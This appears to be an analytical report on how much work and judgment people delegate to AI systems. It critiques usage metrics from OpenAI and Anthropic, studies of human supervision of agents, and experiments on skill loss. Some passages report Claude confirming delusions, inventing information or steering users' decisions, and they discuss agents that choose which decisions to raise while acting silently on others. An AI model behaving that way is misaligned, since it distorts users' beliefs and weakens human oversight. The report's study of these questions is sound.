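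The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the switch from chat to agents, so the increase in tokens does not mean that the lawyers did 13 times as much legal work.

The skills in the table are saved instructions that an agent can reuse. The share of active Codex users who used one rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. If the web manager saves the company's rules for product photos as a skill, later requests can be three words long because the manager has already settled the details. A short prompt therefore doesn't necessarily give an agent much freedom, and a classifier that ignored the skill would overstate how much the user left the agent to decide.

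### Estimating how long a person would have needed

To measure task size, Johnston and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-5 mini, a sample of Codex conversations. It estimated how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI, excluding waiting time. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn only from those who let OpenAI train on their data.

The share of these users who sent at least one request that the model estimated would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period. OpenAI's summary describes this increase as nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The figure measures growth in the share of users who sent at least one such request, and the number of requests could have grown by more or less.

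A share of this kind also rises when people simply send more requests. If a fraction q of all requests are very long, and a user sends n requests a month, the chance that at least one is very long is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of requests are eight-hour tasks, a user who makes 21 requests a month has a 2.1% chance of making at least one such request, and a user who makes 300 has a 26% chance. A fourteenfold increase in requests per user could therefore produce the whole rise without any shift towards longer tasks. But the same formula applied to the one-hour figures implies an increase of only about 2.8 times. The two results should match if only the number of requests had changed, so the mix of requests probably did shift towards long tasks. The formula treats all users as alike, although they differ, and assumes that the labels are right. If the model wrongly labelled one request in a thousand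 as an eight-hour task, a user who made 300 requests would have the same 26% chance of being counted without having delegated any task that long.

To check the estimates, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. The model's estimates were usually longer than the fastest people's times, which is unsurprising since those people are mostly competitive programmers.

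The test shows that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but it provides little support for the eight-hour figure. Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles for timed contests, unlike a day's work on a company's own software. A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If the model doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but four-hour tasks would count as eight-hour ones.

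Estimates for ordinary chats have varied a lot too. In November 2025 Anthropic calculated from 100,000 Claude.ai conversations that the average task would take a person 1.4 hours without AI. Its January 2026 report gave an average of 3.1 hours for conversations from November 2025. People's tasks can't have doubled in length in a few weeks, so the samples or methods presumably differed. Trends measured with one method are more reliable than the estimate for any single date.

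The OpenAI figures also describe what users asked for, whether or not Codex managed it. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, instead counts only work that succeeded. One model shortens the transcript and keeps the code changes. A second model estimates how long an engineer would have needed for the successful parts, leaving out work the user rejected. This method is better for estimating how much work agents have done. The request also matters for measuring delegation, because someone who asks for a week's work and gets a broken result still tried to delegate it.

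People seem to hand over the largest piece of work first. Users were more than twice as likely to request work that would take a person over an hour in the first turn of a Codex thread as in the fourth. Later turns were mostly narrower corrections and additions, so a simple average over all turns would understate how much work people initially handed over.

### How long agents run

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That was nearly 88% more than in early April. Outside OpenAI, running times were much lower, and the typical user ran agents only occasionally.

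Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of single turns in Claude Code rather than daily totals. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted about 25 minutes or more, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and ambition. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks.

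An agent's running time differs from the time a person would need for the same task. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Comparing that figure with a 45-minute turn doesn't show that people let the model do only a small part of what it could, because the agent might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes.

### Autonomy in chat and in Claude Code

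In June 2026, Anthropic again used its five-point autonomy score to measure who made the choices, which none of the units discussed so far measures. Translations and calculations scored low, while websites, games and presentations scored high because making them requires choosing among many acceptable versions.

Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork together. It scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the gap was 0.53 points. About two-thirds of the overall gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest came from people using Claude Code to produce different things.

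To illustrate such a split with invented numbers, suppose half of the outputs in chat are translations with a score of 2.0 and half are websites with a score of 3.6, for an average of 2.8. In Claude Code, 40% are translations with a score of 2.3 and 60% are websites with a score of 3.9, for an average of 3.26. Of the 0.46-point gap, 0.3 comes from both types scoring higher in Claude Code and 0.16 comes from its larger share of websites.

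The difference is most striking for blog posts. Requests were similar across the products, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

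The comparison can't establish that Claude Code makes people delegate more. People who want to shape every paragraph will probably open a chat, and those who want a finished draft may prefer an agent. Claude Code can also save the post as a file on the user's computer, where the user can rewrite half of it without sending Claude another message. Some of the 13 rounds in chat may be the same kind of editing, which Anthropic could record because it happened in the conversation. The gap is good evidence that people leave more to Claude within a Claude Code session, but weaker evidence about who decided what the published post said.

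### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can also turn on automatic approval for all actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

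This is plausible, but interruptions would probably have increased anyway. Users who approve every step can prevent mistakes by refusing permission, so they only need to interrupt once they stop approving each step. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they correct or inform Claude in the middle of about 3% of turns. This rate may be low partly because users often have no reason to step in during a 45-second turn.

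Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These pauses are among the best evidence in any usage log that a person made a decision, because the log contains both the options and the reply. But the agent decides which choices to raise. If it asks a shop's web manager what color the "Buy" button should be but changes how the shop rounds prices without asking, the log will record a consultation only on the less important matter.

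Anthropic examined 998,481 separate tool calls made by agents that customers built on its API. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. It rated 0.8% as irreversible. A person was involved in 67% of tool calls for complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest goals.

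Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent moderates messages, the people who wrote them aren't supervising the agent. The figures can also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review results later, outside the recorded data.

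The 0.8% share of irreversible actions also depends on counting individual tool calls. Suppose an agent reads 199 price lists and then orders €40,000 worth of oak. Only one of its 200 actions (0.5%) is irreversible, but it is the only one the owner cares about. Agents that take many small steps also contribute more tool calls to the sample. Agents could therefore make a large share of the irreversible decisions even if few of their actions are irreversible.

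Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and shouldn't require them to approve every action. The Claude Code data give this view some support, but most of those sessions are about software, where a user can run the program to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that this style of supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

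### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The most detailed figures on supervision come from a single company, Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied its workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, they combined employment records and AI usage data with calendars, staff surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews. Outside analysts of usage logs have almost none of this information.

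At Anthropic, by August 2026, agents ran for six hours for every hour that an employee worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the study added up the running time of agent sessions that employees directed, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and divided the total by employees' working hours, assumed to be 40 a week each. The six-hour figure excludes fully autonomous agents, which would raise it.

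Other choices would lower the six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours. That ratio means 240 agent hours a week for each employee, assuming a 40-hour week. If people at Anthropic work 60 hours a week, the ratio is four to one. Shorter waits may also count as running time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. A waiting agent may have left a decision to the employee, or it may have finished its task while the employee was away.

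Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures for several departments:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of an employee's agent output |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
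| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The calculation assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours of reading corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens a week. A week has only 168 hours, as Hochstein notes, so engineers at Anthropic can't be reading most of what their agents produce.

Engineers may not need to read everything their agents write. Much of it is intermediate, such as test results and abandoned attempts, and an engineer can run a program instead of reading it. In a contract or a set of accounts, the wording and the numbers are the product, so the 26 and 43 hours are arguably more worrying than the 424. A lawyer who skips half of what the agents write can't run a test to find out whether that half contains a bad clause.

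Employees have responded by managing agents and building tools to manage them. This "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions with Claude. Some employees also delegate supervision to agents. One uses an agent to sort other agents' requests, and others have one agent review another's output. A second agent might catch mistakes that a tired person would miss. Delegating supervision also makes the usage figures ambiguous, since extra tokens could come from more checking or from a person who has stopped checking.

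Some decisions have probably moved into meetings, which usage data don't cover. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. The company tripled in size over the year, which would increase meeting time anyway, but the increase is also consistent with people discussing what to do and agents then doing it.

Managers also put more weight on judgment and autonomy when hiring, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein worries that if companies stop hiring beginners, they may eventually lack senior engineers who can tell whether an agent's work is any good.

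### Whether machine activity measures work or authority

One objection is that tokens and running time measure only machine activity. A wordier model generates more tokens for the same result. A faster one needs less running time, and Anthropic released a mode for one of its models that generates text 2.5 times as fast. An agent that runs all night without completing its task still adds a lot to both measures.

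This criticism of tokens as a measure of work is partly right. At Anthropic, engineers' code submissions grew about fivefold in six months, and Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code isn't necessarily better code. But they also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The comparison isn't an experiment, because the engineers chose when to adopt agents, but it suggests that the extra output wasn't mostly waste.

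Staff estimates are a useful contrast to the machine hours. When Anthropic surveyed its employees in 2025, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Agents have improved since, so the answers would probably be higher now. Still, an employee could run agents for 240 hours a week while closely supervising nearly all the work that matters.

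The objection is stronger when it comes to authority. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns, so the difference came largely from users being more involved. Across types of output, average autonomy and token use had a correlation of 0.68, so big jobs such as building an app tend to leave Claude more choices than small ones such as answering a question. But that correlation doesn't show that someone who uses twice as many tokens on the same kind of job has handed over more decisions.

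Activity figures can still put an upper bound on how much work people check. If an employee's agents write 43 hours of text a week, the employee can't have read it all, even if company policy requires human review. The company then has to control the work through tests, checks of samples, limits on what the agents may do, or review by other agents.

An AI company could measure authority more directly by counting how often a person first approved each kind of consequential action, such as spending money, emailing a customer or publishing code. Anthropic already records approvals in Claude Code, but for agents on the API, the approval step is usually in the customer's own software. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. At the furniture company, this code might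 show whether timber orders above €5,000 need the purchasing manager's approval. The AI company would have to ask the customer for the code.

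## Whether people still exercise judgment

Token counts and running times can't show whether users still think about the answers they get. *Who's in Charge?* and a Stanford study of Claude conversations come closer, because their classifiers assess how far Claude's judgment might replace the user's and what users do with its output.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment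 by pressuring them to put the economy first even though they love nature. It might also distort their actions if they were short of time and had it write a public comment that didn't express their view.

Under this definition, deferring to an AI system or losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. If the purchasing manager at the furniture company follows every recommendation from Claude and gets the oak the company wanted, the manager has delegated the decisions without being disempowered.

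A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values or what they did next. The study therefore mainly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Doctors have this potential too, because they control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their illness, but whether a patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that power.

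The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
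| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life |

The 1 in 113 figure for moderate distortion of actions is probably the most relevant to decision delegation, since this level covers users who hand over significant but isolated decisions. Someone who resigns because a chatbot said to would probably count as moderate at most, because the severe level requires handing over many decisions across different areas.

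The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be treated as precise estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". If the model wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severely distorting beliefs, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate.

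About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In one common pattern, users asked for complete scripts for messages to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending.

The rate for business and finance is only about 1.2%, according to Anthropic's summary. This is weak evidence that people still exercise judgment at work, because the classifiers look for decisions that involve personal values. Choosing a timber supplier doesn't seem to be one, but it is the sort of decision that companies would hand over early in a gradual shift to AI.

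### Regret, ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. That is roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some of the users who acted had sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then came back with remarks like "it wasn't me".

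These figures are probably lower bounds, because the method can detect regret only if someone expresses it in the same conversation. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, so about 2% of them showed signs of regret or other harm. In the rest, people may have ignored the advice, followed it happily, or regretted it without telling Claude.

Users can rate Claude's answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but this is partly by definition, since regret is one of those signs. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave favorable ratings. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether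 people still exercise judgment, because those who have been misled most may be the least likely to complain.

This matters because developers train AI systems using preference models, which predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgment. When they used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much.

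Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They used the same classifiers throughout, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise, though it might explain the dip in Anthropic's automation share. A shift in topics can't fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within the high-risk topics.

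But the people who rate conversations, or their reasons for doing so, may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and another 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the share rises from 5% to about 7% without any change in how people make decisions. Users may also have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with Claude. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't establish that people were handing over more of their judgment.

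### Important work with people in the lead

The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford studied a much broader range of decisions in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on 249,834 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The lab received only aggregate results.

One classifier rated the task in each conversation by how hard it would be to undo, who would see the result, and how much damage a mistake could do:

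| Level | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Users mainly adapted the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ephemeral: private and fully reversible | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational: moderate stakes within a team | A draft presentation for colleagues | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential: affects outsiders, is hard to undo, or matters a lot internally | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
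| High-stakes: irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | A regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

The top two levels, consequential and high-stakes work, add up to 56%. Anthropic describes this as over half of Claude conversations, but the percentages leave out the 34% of conversations that had no actionable task. The two levels therefore made up about 37% of all conversations. A separate question supports this reading, because 7.8% of all conversations were classified as having high-stakes tasks, which is about 12% of the 66% that had an actionable task.

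The result is also weaker evidence of delegation than it seems, because the classifier rated the importance of the task under discussion, regardless of which part of it the user gave to Claude. It would probably give the same rating whether a lawyer asked Claude to write a contract or only to correct its spelling.

Another classifier labeled 72% of conversations "human leads, AI assists", and only 18% as work that Claude did alone or with minimal human input. Anthropic summarizes this as people setting the direction. But "human leads, AI assists" was defined to mean that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". If the purchasing manager pastes in three offers and tells Claude to pick one, Claude can't do the task without the offers, so the classifier could reasonably label the conversation as human-led even though Claude made the choice.

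The differences between tasks fit this interpretation. Claude worked mostly alone in 59% of conversations about making presentations, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. A patient has to describe their symptoms before Claude can advise them, but may then do whatever Claude recommends. Health was among the topics with the most disempowerment potential in Sharma and colleagues' study, so the same conversation could count as strongly human-led in one study and as a risk to the person's judgment in the other.

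How users handled the output is better evidence. At every level of importance, they most often adapted it significantly to their own needs. The share who appeared to use it unchanged fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones, and some of those people may have edited it later. People who rework a text have at least noticed what it says. But adapting the output includes asking Claude to change it, so someone could adjust the tone of a contract repeatedly without considering whether to sign it.

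Adapting was less common for high-stakes tasks than for consequential ones, while asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first suggest that people examine the output most closely when a lot depends on it, but later warn that human oversight might weaken where it matters most. Both are plausible, because someone who asks what a clause in a settlement means could be checking Claude's work or could be unable to judge it.

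Users also showed clear signs of thinking for themselves. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79% of those the user tried to fix it. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the classifier judged the friction productive 82% of the time, though users can only challenge the mistakes they notice.

All these labels have had very little testing. For each question, the team compared Claude's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the questions until it reached 100%. Even without any rewriting, a classifier that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time. The team's perfect score is even weaker evidence because they used the same ten conversations to improve the questions. They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations,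 but this mainly tested whether the answers varied, not whether they were correct.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The purchasing manager in the earlier example asks Claude to choose among three suppliers' offers and orders from the one it picks. Shao and colleagues' classifiers would probably call the task consequential, because it commits the company's money to an outside supplier, and could call the conversation human-led. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers would probably find no disempowerment potential in a routine business purchase. Each label would be correct by its own definition, even though Claude chose the supplier.

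People can bring important work to Claude, appear to lead most conversations, and rarely show signs of severe disempowerment, yet still routinely accept its recommendations. Neither study measures how often this happens. Their results do count against the view that most chatbot users have stopped engaging with the answers, because users who visibly surrender control of their lives are rare and only a minority appear to copy the output unchanged.

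Neither result extends to agents or to business customers' automated systems, where people may see much less of the work. Shao and colleagues excluded Claude Code and Cowork, and their sample covers only about two weeks, so it can't show a trend. Their data include tables that cross each question with the others. The share of high-stakes conversations in which Claude worked mostly alone would be more informative about delegation than the 56% or the 72%.

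Sharma and colleagues also describe how small losses of judgment could affect society. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their members' decisions no longer reflect their own values, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want, even while humans remain nominally involved. This connects individual conversations to the gradual disempowerment argument, but testing it would require evidence about which teams succeed and how they make decisions.

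### What people say they learn

People also need to keep enough skill to judge an AI system's work. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users about their jobs. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. It could then compare people who used Claude mostly for automation with people who worked more collaboratively.

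People who delegated more to AI were more optimistic about how it would affect their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. Overall, 68% of respondents reported learning more with AI, and this share was about the same however much they delegated.

Anthropic warns that the survey answers are self-assessments and don't rule out skill erosion. A programmer, for example, might report learning a lot about managing agents while forgetting how to find a bug without one. Because the automation share measures the delegation of tasks rather than decisions, the survey can't show whether people who hand over decisions learn less.

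The sample probably favors satisfied users. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, and anyone who stopped using Claude because their work was getting worse is unlikely to be in the data. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Optimists may also be more willing to delegate, although the results changed little when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude.

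### What happens when the AI is taken away

Experiments can test skill directly by removing the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

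This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants pass that test. In a second experiment, they screened everyone before the chatbot was available. The gap shrank, with the chatbot group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so part of this difference may reflect motivation.

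An experiment lasting about 15 minutes can't show someone losing an established skill. The control group had just practiced on a series of similar problems, and many chatbot users had not, so the result is better evidence that asking for answers replaces practice than that it weakens existing skills.

Longer studies suggest a similar pattern among students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Access to GPT-4 improved their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In a trial by Barcaui, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later.

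Observational data also suggest that people can produce better-looking work while their skills weaken. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Fan notes that their performance fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones.

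The effect is sometimes positive. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The benefits were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, several of the negative results don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

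The best evidence on working professionals in Fan's review is an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Even this experiment concerns learning something new, however. Together, the studies make a good case that using AI to get answers can impair learning, but provide much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have.

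Fan argues that usage data mostly capture skilled people applying what they know, while experiments mostly study people who are still learning. This could explain why the survey's results look so much better than those of the experiments. The purchasing manager may have 20 years of experience with sawmills, enough to spot a bad recommendation. A trainee who lets Claude rank the offers from the first day may never learn to spot one, but will later be expected to check Claude's choices.

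The logs could make both buyers look equally competent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people later did worse without AI than their performance with it suggested. A company that sees good purchasing decisions in its chat logs therefore can't conclude that its buyers could still make them without AI.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

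A transcript can show judgment when people write it down. A manager choosing an oak supplier might tell Claude that reliable delivery matters more than price, reject the sawmill it recommends because that sawmill sent damp oak last year, or point out that it forgot the shipping costs. A transcript can also show people giving up their judgment, as when a user writes "tell me what to do" before every decision. Labeling errors aside, counts of either are minimums, because people can weigh a recommendation or accept it without writing anything more.

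Anthropic faced the same limit in its AI Fluency Index, a study of how skillfully people use Claude. The Decoder reports that only 11 of the 24 behaviors in the index's underlying framework are directly visible in chats. The others include telling people that AI helped produce the work they receive.

Interviews and observation can add some of the missing context. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for Google's Jigsaw unit. These users consistently felt that AI had given them more agency. Their accounts are important evidence about why people delegate, but people can be mistaken about how much control they have, just as someone who has adopted a false belief can still give a thumbs up.

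To find out whether a buyer still exercises judgment, a researcher could ask the buyer to rank the offers before seeing Claude's ranking. In a test with no real orders, the researcher could plant a mistake, such as a missing delivery charge, in some of Claude's recommendations. The results would show how often the buyer switches from a good choice to a bad one, which is close to what Shaw and Nave measured with puzzles.

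Measuring skill requires testing people without AI, ideally again months later. Fan proposes linking consenting users' usage records to their results on such tests, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts. Anthropic has already linked usage to survey answers. Adding a test would show whether the 68% who say they are learning more can do more on their own.

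## Why a steady percentage can hide growing delegation

Even if a company labeled every conversation correctly, its percentages could miss a large increase in delegation. A percentage usually describes one product, but people move work between products. It is also a share of conversations with AI, so it doesn't measure how much of their work people bring to AI.

### Adding up two products

Let wᵢ be product i's share of all the work people do with AI, and dᵢ the share of the work in that product that they delegate. The overall delegated share is

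D = Σᵢ wᵢ × dᵢ.

Here is an invented example with two products. A unit of work could be an hour that an experienced person would need without AI.

| | Work in chat | Delegated in chat | Work in agents | Delegated in agents | Delegated overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 80 units | 50% | 20 units | 75% | 55 of 100 units (55%) |
| Year 2 | 100 units | 45% | 200 units | 75% | 195 of 300 units (65%) |

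A company that published figures for the two products separately would report that the delegated share fell by five points in chat and did not change in agents. Yet the overall share rises by ten points, and the amount of delegated work more than triples.

To see where the ten points come from, split the change in D into two sums:

ΔD = Σᵢ w̄ᵢ × Δdᵢ + Σᵢ d̄ᵢ × Δwᵢ.

Δ means the change between the two years, and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the change within products, and the second is the change in the mix of products.

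Chat's share of the work falls from 80% to 33.3%, and the average of the two is 56.7%. Multiplying this average by the five-point fall in chat's delegated share gives −2.8 points. Agents add nothing to this effect because their delegated share stays at 75%. The mix effect comes from work moving from chat to agents. Chat loses 46.7 points of the total work at an average delegated share of 47.5%, which subtracts 22.2 points. Agents gain the same 46.7 points at 75%, which adds 35.0. The mix effect is therefore +12.8 points, and the two effects add up to +10 points.

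The averages avoid an arbitrary choice of year. The change within products would be −4.0 points with year 1's weights and −1.7 points with year 2's.

The mix effect can reflect real delegation. If the purchasing manager at the furniture company stops discussing suppliers in a chat and has an agent choose them, the manager has delegated more, even though both products' percentages may stay the same. But the mix also shifts when agents take on work that nobody did before, such as checking every competitor's prices each night. The formula can't distinguish these cases. In the example, D rises even though people keep more work for themselves than before, 105 units compared with 45.

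The result also depends on what the company counts. Say that one chat conversation does one unit of work and one agent session does ten. A company that counts each conversation or session once would find 80 conversations and 2 sessions in year 1, then 100 and 20 in year 2. Another company might count individual requests to the model, with one request per chat conversation and five for every unit of agent work. The same behavior then produces three different trends:

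| What the company counts | Delegated share, year 1 | Delegated share, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units of work | 55% | 65% |
| Conversations and agent sessions | 51% | 50% |
| Individual requests | 64% | 72% |

In the middle row, delegation looks flat while the amount of delegated work grows from 55 units to 195.

### Coding leaves the chat window

Something like this seems to have happened with Claude as coding moved from Claude.ai to the API. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in API traffic and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai.

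Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. The average US wage for the tasks people brought there fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the schooling needed to understand their prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic attributes these changes partly to programmers taking demanding work to another product, and partly to newcomers asking about sports results and the weather. Someone who saw only the chat figures might wrongly conclude that people had begun to trust Claude with less demanding work.

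Migration can also lower the automation share in chat while increasing automation overall. For example, a chat service might have 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are automated. Programmers have 200 of these conversations, and 140 of theirs are automated. They then move all 200 jobs to an agent, which handles 180 of them with little human input. Chat is left with 360 automated conversations out of 800, so its share falls from 50% to 45%, while the total number of automated jobs rises from 500 to 540.

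Migration can also raise the automation share on Claude.ai. Anthropic describes the coding that left Claude.ai as mostly collaborative, and removing collaborative conversations raises the automation share of those that remain. Without figures for the work that left, nobody outside the company can tell how migration affected the small changes in the Claude.ai series.

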